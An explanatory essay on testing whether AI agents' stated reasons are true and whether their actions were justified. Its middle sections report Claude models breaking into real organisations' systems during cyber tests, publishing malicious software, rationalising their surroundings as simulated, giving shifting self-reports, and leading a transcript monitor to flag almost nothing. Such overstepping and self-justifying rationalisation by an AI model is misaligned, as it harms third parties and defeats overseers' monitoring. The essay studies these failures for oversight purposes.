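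*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gave agents the prompt for one decision followed by part of the reasoning from another, using 396 mismatched pairs. The borrowed reasoning substantially affected what the agents chose. The effect was weaker when the agent already strongly preferred an action (a correlation of −0.42, or −0.18 after controlling for how far through the reasoning the test was done). So if the booking agent was still undecided when it wrote "neither traveller will fly", the sentence may well have mattered, but it probably mattered less if the agent was already 95% likely to cancel.

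A newer method, described in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), estimates which parts of a model's reasoning mattered without relying on the model's own account. It divides a chain of thought into units and estimates how much each one affects the probability of the text that follows. The number of times the model must process the text grows only in proportion to the number of units. Across five datasets and four models, the method's scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods.

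Comparing an agent's decision with its reasoning is harder than it sounds, because someone first has to extract the decision from free text. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the rate of mismatches between stated and actual choices varied about tenfold depending on whether the decision was extracted by searching for the last matching phrase or by reading a tag in which the agent had marked it. An airline making this comparison should have its agent write each decision in a fixed field.

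### Reversing a step of the reasoning

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) contradicted a step of an agent's reasoning to see whether its answer would change. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, first wrote out its reasoning and answer to a question. A program then reversed the logic of the first step, and the agent wrote new later steps and a new answer. Another model scored the similarity S between the old answer a and the new answer a* from 0 to 1. The answer's sensitivity to the change is φ = 1 − S(a, a*).

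If the answer stays nearly the same despite a strong contradiction, Khanzadeh counts it as a violation of faithfulness.

| Kind of question | Average sensitivity φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the first step was altered to deny that people cause climate change, but the agent's final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh calls the reasoning on factual questions "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that the answer comes from what the model has memorised.

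This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. In those runs the answer may still have depended on the reasoning, so an unchanged answer can mean either that the model ignored its reasoning or that it corrected it. The numbers are also questionable. The paper describes 500 queries but bases its overall violation rate of 77% on 30 traces, too few to produce the three percentages in the table.

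The difference between mathematics and the other subjects is still informative, because a model can recall the cause of global warming but has to work out an unfamiliar sum. The booking agent's decision is probably more like the sum, since a model can't have memorised what one passenger wanted on one evening.

### The reading that Anthropic withdrew

The fullest public test of an agent's stated reasons began when Anthropic retracted its own explanation. On 30 July 2026, the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

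The July report stated that Claude believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). Anthropic withdrew that reading on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

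Meanwhile, transcripts that the first search missed revealed a fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined only briefly. The main inquiry covers Claude Mythos 5, an unreleased research model of similar ability, and the older Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 worried the company most. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and how it answered questions

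The investigators first read the chain of thought. In it, Mythos 5 described 72% of the results of its actions as simulated and did not address whether another 27% were real. It clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times. One of those times, it noted that the repository's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the repository was real, but concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

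Read this way, the record supports the July conclusion, but the method is weak because the investigators were checking the model's account against itself. Some passages point the other way. In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful, so the passages are only weak evidence that the model didn't care whether the internet was real.

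The investigators also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model a question. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. This had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and it was close to zero when the software was published. A summary replaced the older history twice during the run. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second, so the answers depended heavily on how the history was worded.

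Mythos 5's stated reasons also depended on who would supposedly read them. When the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13%. If it admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It retreated and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

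At least some of these answers must be false, because they contradict each other. An answer to a follow-up question is new text generated after the original run, and general questions often got different answers from pointed ones. An airline that asks its agent the next morning why it cancelled will face the same problem, so it should ask several times in different words and treat a reason that changes with the wording as unreliable.

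### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the investigators showed each result to a separate copy of the model without the earlier part of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, compared with about 1% in the original reasoning. So the model could have drawn the right conclusion, but something in the run's context kept it from doing so.

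That gap exaggerates the bias. The investigators asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas the original model only commented when the subject came up. The original had also read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to doubt that a website was real. The same comparison is fairer for the research model because it covered a period when that model was explicitly debating the question. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of the real internet, while its own reasoning judged 31% that way.

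### Rerunning the model with edited evidence

Resampling comes closest to testing whether the stated reason caused the action. The investigators returned to a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence the model saw, and ran it again many times. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought everything was simulated, clues that the internet was real should have made it go ahead less often.

Clues that the internet was real made no clear difference to the model's actions. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, these clues raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Clues that the internet was fake made no clear difference to its actions either.

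A single line stating flatly that the host was on the public internet did work. With that line in place, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The claim that everything was simulated therefore seems to have had some effect. The model behaved as if it needed that claim in order to continue, and would keep it on almost any evidence short of certainty. (A line that blunt may also have acted partly as an instruction to stop.)

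The reruns also revealed an influence missing from the model's stated reasons. The investigators inserted a message limiting the exercise to the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when this message was the latest item in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three more turns of its own activity followed the message. Anthropic suspects that the model continues mainly because it has already started. Only an experiment is likely to reveal such an influence, as with the position of the stockings.

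Resampling from edited transcripts can't fully recreate the original conditions, and in the longer reruns another Claude model simulated the results of each action. The misconduct before the chosen point stays in the transcript and may make the model more likely to continue it. Language models graded most of the outcomes, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will affect both conditions being compared.

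### Reading the internal activations

The investigators also compared the text with the model's internal activations. They used natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, and a simpler tool that scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, but for 44 of these (19%) the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. The second tool found activity linked to words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was describing a simulation (11.6% of positions in the text) than in similar passages (8.2%). For 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoders' descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing".

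Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence. The autoencoders' output can include made-up details, and a model writing an argument for continuing is building a justification whether or not it believes the argument. A tool that explains a model in fluent prose needs the same testing as the model's own explanation.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable for finding out what reasons a model gives. But resampling deserves more weight for finding out whether a reason affected the action, because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself being accurate.

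### How the three models differed

The same methods gave quite different results for the three models.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason for continuing | The internet was simulated | The internet was a replica, and the systems were other contestants' targets | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Effect of clues that the target was real | It admitted the possibility more often but acted much the same | It stopped slightly more often | None |
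| What stopped it reliably | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Reasoning that began by stating the target was real | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Response when challenged | Usually denied any risk | Always admitted at least some bias | Always conceded that it had no permission |

Opus 4.7's stated reason, that it was allowed to attack the real company, held up best. Evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against the target (67%, compared with 69%), but a banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading. The stated reason was probably the real one, although it was a poor one. When the investigators replayed key moments, the model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

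The research model shows how misleading a single trace can be. In the original run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. The July report described this as a cautiously hopeful sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

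The model's stated reason still had some influence. The model never stopped when the investigators made the company look fictitious, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Its behavior also depended on whether it could quit. When it had a command for ending the task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline.

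The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident tried to abandon its task eight times, but another configuration error prevented it. It never described its surroundings as simulated, and in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found no single cause in training for the bias towards calling things simulated, but it suggests that models trained largely in simulations may default to that conclusion when unsure. If so, Mythos 5 may have been partly repeating a conclusion that was usually right in training. That would make its account less dishonest but no more reliable.

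A second team, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has since found something similar. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute recreated the test in simulation and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model describes the situation as a test in its reasoning.

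### How the reasoning misled a monitor

False reasons can also mislead the systems that monitor an agent. Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the three main incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

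But removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, because the same monitor would have caught the research model only because the model mentioned the harm it had done in its reasoning. It is safer to have one monitor read the whole transcript and another read only the actions, and to examine cases where they disagree. For the booking agent, the second monitor would see a question about options followed by a cancellation, without the sentence that makes the cancellation sound sensible.

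### Asking a model to explain another system's action

Some operators use a language model to explain another system's decisions. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this on a program that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation. At each step, a language model received the program's estimates and its action, and wrote a sentence explaining the action.

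The researchers selected steps where the program had moved generation in the wrong direction although its own planner rated an opposite move as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 such actions, and Gemini justified 19 of 20. The explanations quoted the right figures but presented the mistake as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast. None of the models had access to the score the program used to rank its options, so their accounts of its reasons were guesses.

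The percentages are weaker evidence about language models in general than they seem. Raval and colleagues asked the model to explain why the program chose the action, which assumes there was a good reason, and told it to focus on practical implications and not the mathematics. They acknowledge the objection that they asked for a justification and got one. They also didn't record how they picked the 20 cases, and newer models may do better.

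In another test, the program received false demand readings for ten steps. None of the 30 explanations flagged a problem, and each fluently described the false conditions. The error was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, so it may have been too small for any reasonable check to catch.

The airline can avoid the first trap fairly easily. It could ask a model whether the passenger's message supported cancelling both seats, and what the agent should have done if it didn't, rather than asking "why did the agent cancel both seats?" Raval and colleagues propose wording of this kind but haven't tested whether it helps.

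### Whether only transparent systems can explain themselves

Langley (*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, 2019) would reject most of these explanations from the start. Langley holds that an explanation must give genuine insight into why an agent acted, not a plausible story made up afterwards. Langley therefore argues that agents should make decisions in transparent ways that are easy to communicate, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice".

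The Anthropic inquiry supports the first part of this. Anthropic had full access to its own model, but it accepted a plausible explanation for six weeks and needed thousands of samples to find out what was wrong with that explanation. By contrast, an engineer can see from the waste-store rover's log in minutes why the rover changed course.

But the second part doesn't follow from the first. Langley grants that people's reports of their own reasons are "seldom perfect" and still values them for what they reveal about people's decisions. People's brains are no more transparent than a language model, and courts deal with this by testing what witnesses say. A defender of Langley could answer that we can't redesign people but can choose how to build machines. That is a good argument for transparent designs where they can do the job, but it doesn't show that we can never find out an opaque system's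 reasons. Opus 4.7 is as opaque as Mythos 5, and experiments still gave good grounds for accepting Opus 4.7's stated reason and for doubting Mythos 5's.

The airline could test "neither traveller will fly" the same way. Suppose it reruns the agent 50 times from the moment it read the message, and the agent cancels both seats 40 times. The airline then adds "I still want to go" to the message, and the agent cancels both seats only 5 times in 50. The cancellation rate has fallen by 70 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The airline should also test the instruction to close open requests by morning, both alone and together with the change to the message, in case either the instruction or the original message would have been enough to make the agent cancel.

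With results like these, the airline could tell the passenger with fairly high confidence that the agent misread the message. If the rate barely changes, the airline should not repeat the agent's reason. If the supplier has withdrawn the model and reruns are impossible, the airline can still quote what the agent wrote, as long as it adds that nobody has been able to check the explanation.

Such tests show how the agent tends to behave but not exactly what happened that night, and they take time and money. These limits are acceptable for a lost seat, where a mistaken explanation can be corrected later. Langley's preference for systems that record their reasons as they act is the better rule for a car's braking or a radioactive waste store, where the next failure could kill someone before the reruns are finished.

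## Judging whether the action was justified

Suppose the airline's tests show that the agent cancelled because it took the message to mean that neither traveller would fly. That explains the cancellation but doesn't justify it. In an example from Letia and Groza's *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (2013), a business misses a delivery deadline and blames its supplier. The customer learns what went wrong but gets no reason to accept the delay.

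A justification has to state which norms applied, which took priority, what else the system could have done, and what information it had at the time. A causal account can leave these out.

### The driver who broke the traffic laws

Langley gives the example of a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on the sidewalk, but takes care not to hit other cars or lose control. Afterwards the driver explains that the friend's life seemed to be in danger, and that saving it mattered more than traffic laws or politeness.

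This account identifies the norms the driver overrode and the one that took priority. It also rests on what the driver believed, so it would still hold if the friend turned out to have indigestion, as long as the belief was reasonable. But it doesn't mention alternatives, and the defence fails if the driver knew that an ambulance was around the corner.

Langley says a system has justified agency if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms". Langley hypothesizes that any system that can explain its decisions and follow norms will be able to justify itself without extra mechanisms, because a norm can be stored in much the same way as a goal. A planner can handle "stay off the sidewalk" much as it handles "reach the hospital", so a system that records how it weighed its goals would also record how it weighed its norms.

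Langley points out that an agent might be able to explain its activities and follow norms yet still be unable to justify its actions, so the hypothesis isn't true by definition, though it may sound that way. To test it, researchers would build two extensions of one agent design, one that explains its activities and one that follows norms, then merge them and ask the combined agent to justify itself. If it couldn't do so acceptably without further additions, the hypothesis would be false. That could happen if norms need richer explanations than goals do. For example, mitigating factors can make breaking a norm more acceptable without making it less serious, and ordinary goals have no obvious equivalent.

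A language model that behaves well and produces fluent text about norms isn't a fair test, because the text may have no connection with the model's decisions. Langley wouldn't count such text as an explanation of those decisions.

### A robot that answers for the rules it broke

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, put Langley's definition into practice with a simulated robot. It goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has two rules, where G means "always", F means "eventually" and o is any object for sale:

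- G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)): never leave the store holding something you haven't bought.
- F(leave ∧ holding(o)): leave the store holding the object.

The penalty for breaking a rule is the number of objects for which the robot breaks it. The rule against stealing has a higher priority, so no number of wanted items can make up for one theft. The table shows the penalties for some of the robot's options.

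| Plan | Items stolen | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave (what the robot did) | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and take the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Take both without paying | 2 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

In one exchange, a person asks why the robot didn't leave with everything. The program first checks that the robot did leave something behind, and then whether it could have done otherwise. It could have, so the program looks for the plan that gets both items out of the store with the least serious rule violations, which is to buy the watch and take the glasses without paying. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but "that would have broken more important rules". When the person asks how, it describes the plan. When asked which rules it would have broken, it says that it would have left with glasses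 it hadn't bought and, when pressed, adds that this is worse than leaving without the watch.

The robot also says when a choice was arbitrary. If someone asks why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule.

The robot's defence depends entirely on how its rules are ranked. If both rules had the same priority and weight, the robot would incur a penalty of 1 for buying the glasses, and the same penalty for buying the watch and stealing the glasses. A person who objects to what the robot did may therefore be objecting to the ranking, which somebody chose. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a later version in which a person can add or remove rules in conversation. They can also ask what the robot would have done under different rules and then make the change permanent.

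The robot's answers are faithful because the program compares plans using the same rules that determined the action. Arnold and colleagues consider this essential. They regard a line such as "I'm just trying to help" as manipulative if the norm it invokes plays no part in how the robot decides.

Kasenberg and colleagues asked 89 people recruited online to read five dialogues and rate them on five-point scales. Some read the robot's actual answers. Others read vague answers written by researchers, or answers containing barely translated formulas. The type of answer accounted for 25% of the variation in how well people understood what the robot was trying to say, 28% in how well they felt they understood its decisions, and 12% in trust. The robot's actual answers beat both alternatives on the first two measures. On trust, their advantage over the vague answers wasn't statistically significant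 (p = 0.06).

The program assumes that the robot chose the best plan its rules allowed, so it never checks whether an alternative might have been better. The robot can report that it broke a rule but can't conclude that it was wrong to do so, which is a serious limitation for judging real systems. Langley's hypothesis may have the same weakness, because a system could usually follow norms, and explain its choices in terms of them, yet be unable to recognise a choice it shouldn't have made.

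### Judging the cancellation step by step

People at the airline have to allow for that possibility. Suppose the agent's instructions were to confirm with the passenger before cancelling anything and to close open requests by morning, and that the first instruction took priority. A reviewer could then proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the information available then.** The reviewer cuts off the trace just before the agent called the cancellation tool. What remains is the passenger's message, the booking, the instructions and the descriptions of the tools. The reviewer also notes what the agent could easily have found out, in this case by writing back. The complaint stays out.
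2. **List the norms that applied.** These include the two instructions, the passenger's actual request, the fare rules, any approval limit on refunds, and the law. They also include the ordinary expectation that nobody gives up someone else's seat without asking. Someone other than the agent should draw up the list, since an agent that chooses its norms afterwards can choose the ones it kept.
3. **Compare the alternatives.** The reviewer works out which norms each option would have kept or broken, as in the table below.
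4. **Reach a verdict before looking at the outcome.** The verdict should be the same whether the passenger complained or was delighted.

| Option | Confirm before cancelling | Close requests by morning | The passenger's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set out the options and ask | Kept | Possibly broken | Answered |
| Pass the message to staff | Kept | Probably broken | Answered later |
| Cancel both seats and refund $340 | Broken | Kept | Not answered |

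On these facts, the cancellation wasn't justified. Asking would at most have broken the less important instruction. If the tool could only cancel whole bookings, that might partly excuse the loss of the second seat, but not the failure to ask.

The case would be harder if the refund was going to lapse at midnight and the passenger couldn't be reached. Let p be the probability, on the evidence the agent had, that neither traveller would fly. Cancelling saves $340 if neither flies, but if the passenger still wants to fly, replacing the seat costs an extra C. In money terms, cancelling is better if 340p > C(1 − p), or p > C/(340 + C). If C is $600, p has to be above 0.64. A message asking about the options after one traveller fell ill hardly supports a probability that high. And if the instruction to confirm outranks everything else, as the rule against stealing does for the shopping robot,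 no value of p would justify cancelling without confirmation.

### Why the outcome should stay out of the verdict

The fourth step is the hardest to follow, even for people who agree with it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey. They told 692 people about a man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision from −3 to 3.

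When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. The decision itself was the same whether it succeeded or failed. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

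*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a survey of more than 2,000 people that included a more striking version. The failed operation had a risk of only 2%, compared with 8% for the successful one, so the decision that ended badly was the better one. People still rated that decision lower, at 0.88 compared with 1.66.

This is outcome bias. A related mistake, hindsight bias, makes people who know what happened think it was more likely all along. Together they could easily distort the airline's review. A reviewer who knows the passenger still meant to fly will probably find that obvious from the message and blame the agent for missing it. *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that safety experts have often named hindsight bias as an obstacle to learning from accidents.

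Explicit instructions to ignore the outcome help to some extent. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who had judged with the outcome in mind brought their estimates back down when told to judge as if they didn't know it. But Aiyer and colleagues' results suggest that good intentions aren't enough, so it is safer to withhold the outcome from the reviewer.

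Language models have similar trouble. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models the record of a run in which an agent had sensibly used the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model read it before choosing a tool for the next run. The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note, even though they could see the tools' full records. Telling the model that wrote the lesson to judge whether the decision was "sound given only what was known before the outcome" lowered the rate to 7.5%. The models varied widely, and for five of the 11 the effect was small at most. An airline's agent that learns from complaints could make the same mistake. If a customer complained that a refund lapsed while the agent waited for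 an answer, the agent might learn to stop asking.

Outcomes are still worth counting over many cases. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes are a proxy for the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has enough information to learn the true probabilities. An airline that has seen hundreds of cancellations is closer to having that information than an agent deciding on a single night. If a third of those cancellations led to complaints, the airline should have known that the agent was misreading people, and leaving the agent unchanged would be hard to justify.

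### How people respond to justifications

Whether people accept a verdict is a separate question from whether it is sound. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that have to break one norm to keep another. The experiments compare explanations, which give only the reason for the action, with justifications, which also name the norms and values that the action upheld. Justifications did more to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who thought it had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act but credit it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

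People may respond differently when they are the ones at risk. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students each complete two simulated military missions, following a virtual human or robot partner that was supposed to steer them away from explosives. In each mission, a harmless explosion went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner then said, "I failed to advise you correctly", and blamed a weak sensor. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger.

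Students rated their partner's ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity from 1 to 5.

| Quality and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
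| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Explaining the explosion as an error at least partly restored all three ratings, while explaining it as a choice restored only the ability rating and lowered the benevolence rating. The effect was fairly large (η² = 0.17 for the interaction between explanation, time and quality) and was similar for human and robot partners. Students also liked the partner less when the explosion was explained as a choice (η² = 0.35).

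The comparison is imperfect because only the error explanation admitted a failure, which Kox and colleagues suggest turned it into an apology. The choice explanation was also a thin justification, since it mentioned time but didn't say why time mattered more than the student's safety. That may partly explain why it did worse than the justifications in the larger experiments.

Other results are weaker or mixed. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, people's moral judgements and trust differed little whether a robot defended morally ambiguous behaviour as good, logical or normal. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) studied a dilemma about a lethal military strike and found that people less readily see machines as part of a social structure, which affects the justifications they accept from machines. A clerk who cancelled a booking might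 get some sympathy for following a manager's orders, while an AI agent might not.

### Trust that the system hasn't earned

If a justification can restore trust even among people who think the act was wrong, it can also restore trust that the system doesn't deserve. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, an experimenter controlled the partner and the explosion was scripted. There was no weak sensor and no choice of route, and the words alone changed the ratings. A system that learned to maximise trust could gain it by blaming a sensor whenever it had knowingly put someone at risk.

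Kox and colleagues answer that the aim should be to match trust to the system rather than maximize it. On that view, the fall in perceived benevolence was a sensible response to a partner that put speed before safety. But the explanation only helps if it is true, so somebody has to check it.

The check should be independent, and the checker shouldn't read the agent's defence first. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested language models that judge agents' work and can use tools to gather evidence. A single false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In some cases the judge checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A confident justification from the agent could plausibly have the same effect.

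The checker also needs to be told which norm to check. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a small OpenAI model acting as judge passed 92.3% of the runs that a benchmark's own scoring had failed. It also passed all 11 runs in which human reviewers found that the agent had committed to an action too early, a mistake much like cancelling before asking. The airline should ask its judge whether the passenger confirmed the cancellation before the agent made it, rather than whether the agent handled the request well.

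Admitting fault is a second safeguard, because it gives people a reason to watch the system more closely where it failed. It doesn't necessarily reduce trust more than a denial would. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apologies, denials and compensation after a robot let people down, and found that denials caused the most discomfort. But a system can produce an apology as easily as a defence.

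Correction is harder to fake. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its failure. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), an earlier study of repeated failures found that apologies, denials, explanations and promises all left trust below its original level. These findings are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that words lose their effect if conduct doesn't improve.

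### When to admit fault

A system should admit that its action was unjustified if it had a better option given the information it had at the time. This applies to the booking case, and would apply even if the passenger had been pleased with the refund.

It is also right when the norm that might have justified the act played no part in the decision. Suppose the agent cancelled in order to close the request, and the airline later finds a fare rule that allowed the cancellation. The airline may say that the rule permitted it, but it should also admit that the agent didn't act for that reason. The agent would presumably also cancel when the fare rules didn't allow it.

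Some systems have no relevant norm that could be cited to justify their actions. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited for a crossing light on the sloping part of the curb, which left a student in a wheelchair stuck in the street. The robot had no representation of blocking someone's way. Its makers promised to change its mapping, which was a better response than any defence of what it did.

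If the records can't show whether the agent broke a rule, the airline should say so rather than defend the agent or admit fault on its behalf. An admission can be as misleading as a bad defence. Langley's driver, who saw the red lights, would be lying if they apologised for not noticing them. People may forgive an error more readily than a choice, but a system that took a risk on purpose should say so and name the norm it put first.

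The airline could write to the passenger: "You asked about your options, and our agent cancelled both seats without checking with you. It should have asked. It can no longer cancel a booking without the passenger's confirmation." The airline should include the last sentence only after it has added and tested that restriction.

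## Deciding how much to say

The airline's letter to the passenger is three sentences long. It is based on a trace, the payment provider's records and the results of dozens of reruns, and no passenger would want all of that. A reader may miss a mistake when given too little information to detect it, or so much that they overlook it. Overload is the point at which more explanation worsens the reader's understanding or decisions.

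### Leaving out detail and leaving out causes

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, from its completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. If the airline says that the word "ill" triggered the cancellation, when the agent had weighed the whole message, the explanation is unsound. If it says only that the agent misread the message, the explanation may be sound, but it is incomplete if the instruction to close requests by morning also played a part.

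The researchers tested both qualities on a program that recommends music. The program chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs. They had explanations on paper, and after each song they said why they thought the program had picked it. Their score for understanding was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

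| Soundness | Completeness | Why this song? | What else the sheets covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real decision trees | 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence, an overview of how it works | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the program's confidence | Mostly low scores |
| High | Low | A sample of the real decision trees | 5 similar listeners | Some of the worst scores |
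| Low | High | A rule using a single feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence, an overview | Second-best average, but the three lowest trust ratings |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Completeness helped more than soundness. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or wanted more information about twice as often as the others. Even full explanations didn't prevent every misunderstanding. Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed everything it used.

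Each group had four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. A researcher also sat with each participant and asked about every song, so the study shows what people can learn from a full explanation when they have to pay attention to it. A shift manager reviewing a night's work may not read the explanation at all.

*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar comparison with 21 people who work on software for underwater vehicles. Operators often have to guess what these vehicles are doing, because they can't see them and communications are unreliable. Participants watched three videos in which an operator typed questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" One group saw every likely reason in detail, for instance that the vehicle might be getting a GPS fix before its survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of five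 metres. A second group saw the same reasons in a few words each, and a third saw only the most likely reason, in detail.

People rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each explanation helped them understand what the vehicle was doing. The brief list scored highest at 6.1, followed by the detailed list at 5.6 and the single reason at 5.2. In one video the likeliest reason changed as more data arrived, so the system that gave only one reason seemed inconsistent. Nobody tested whether people understood as well as they said they did. The significance tests also seem to treat each person's three ratings as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

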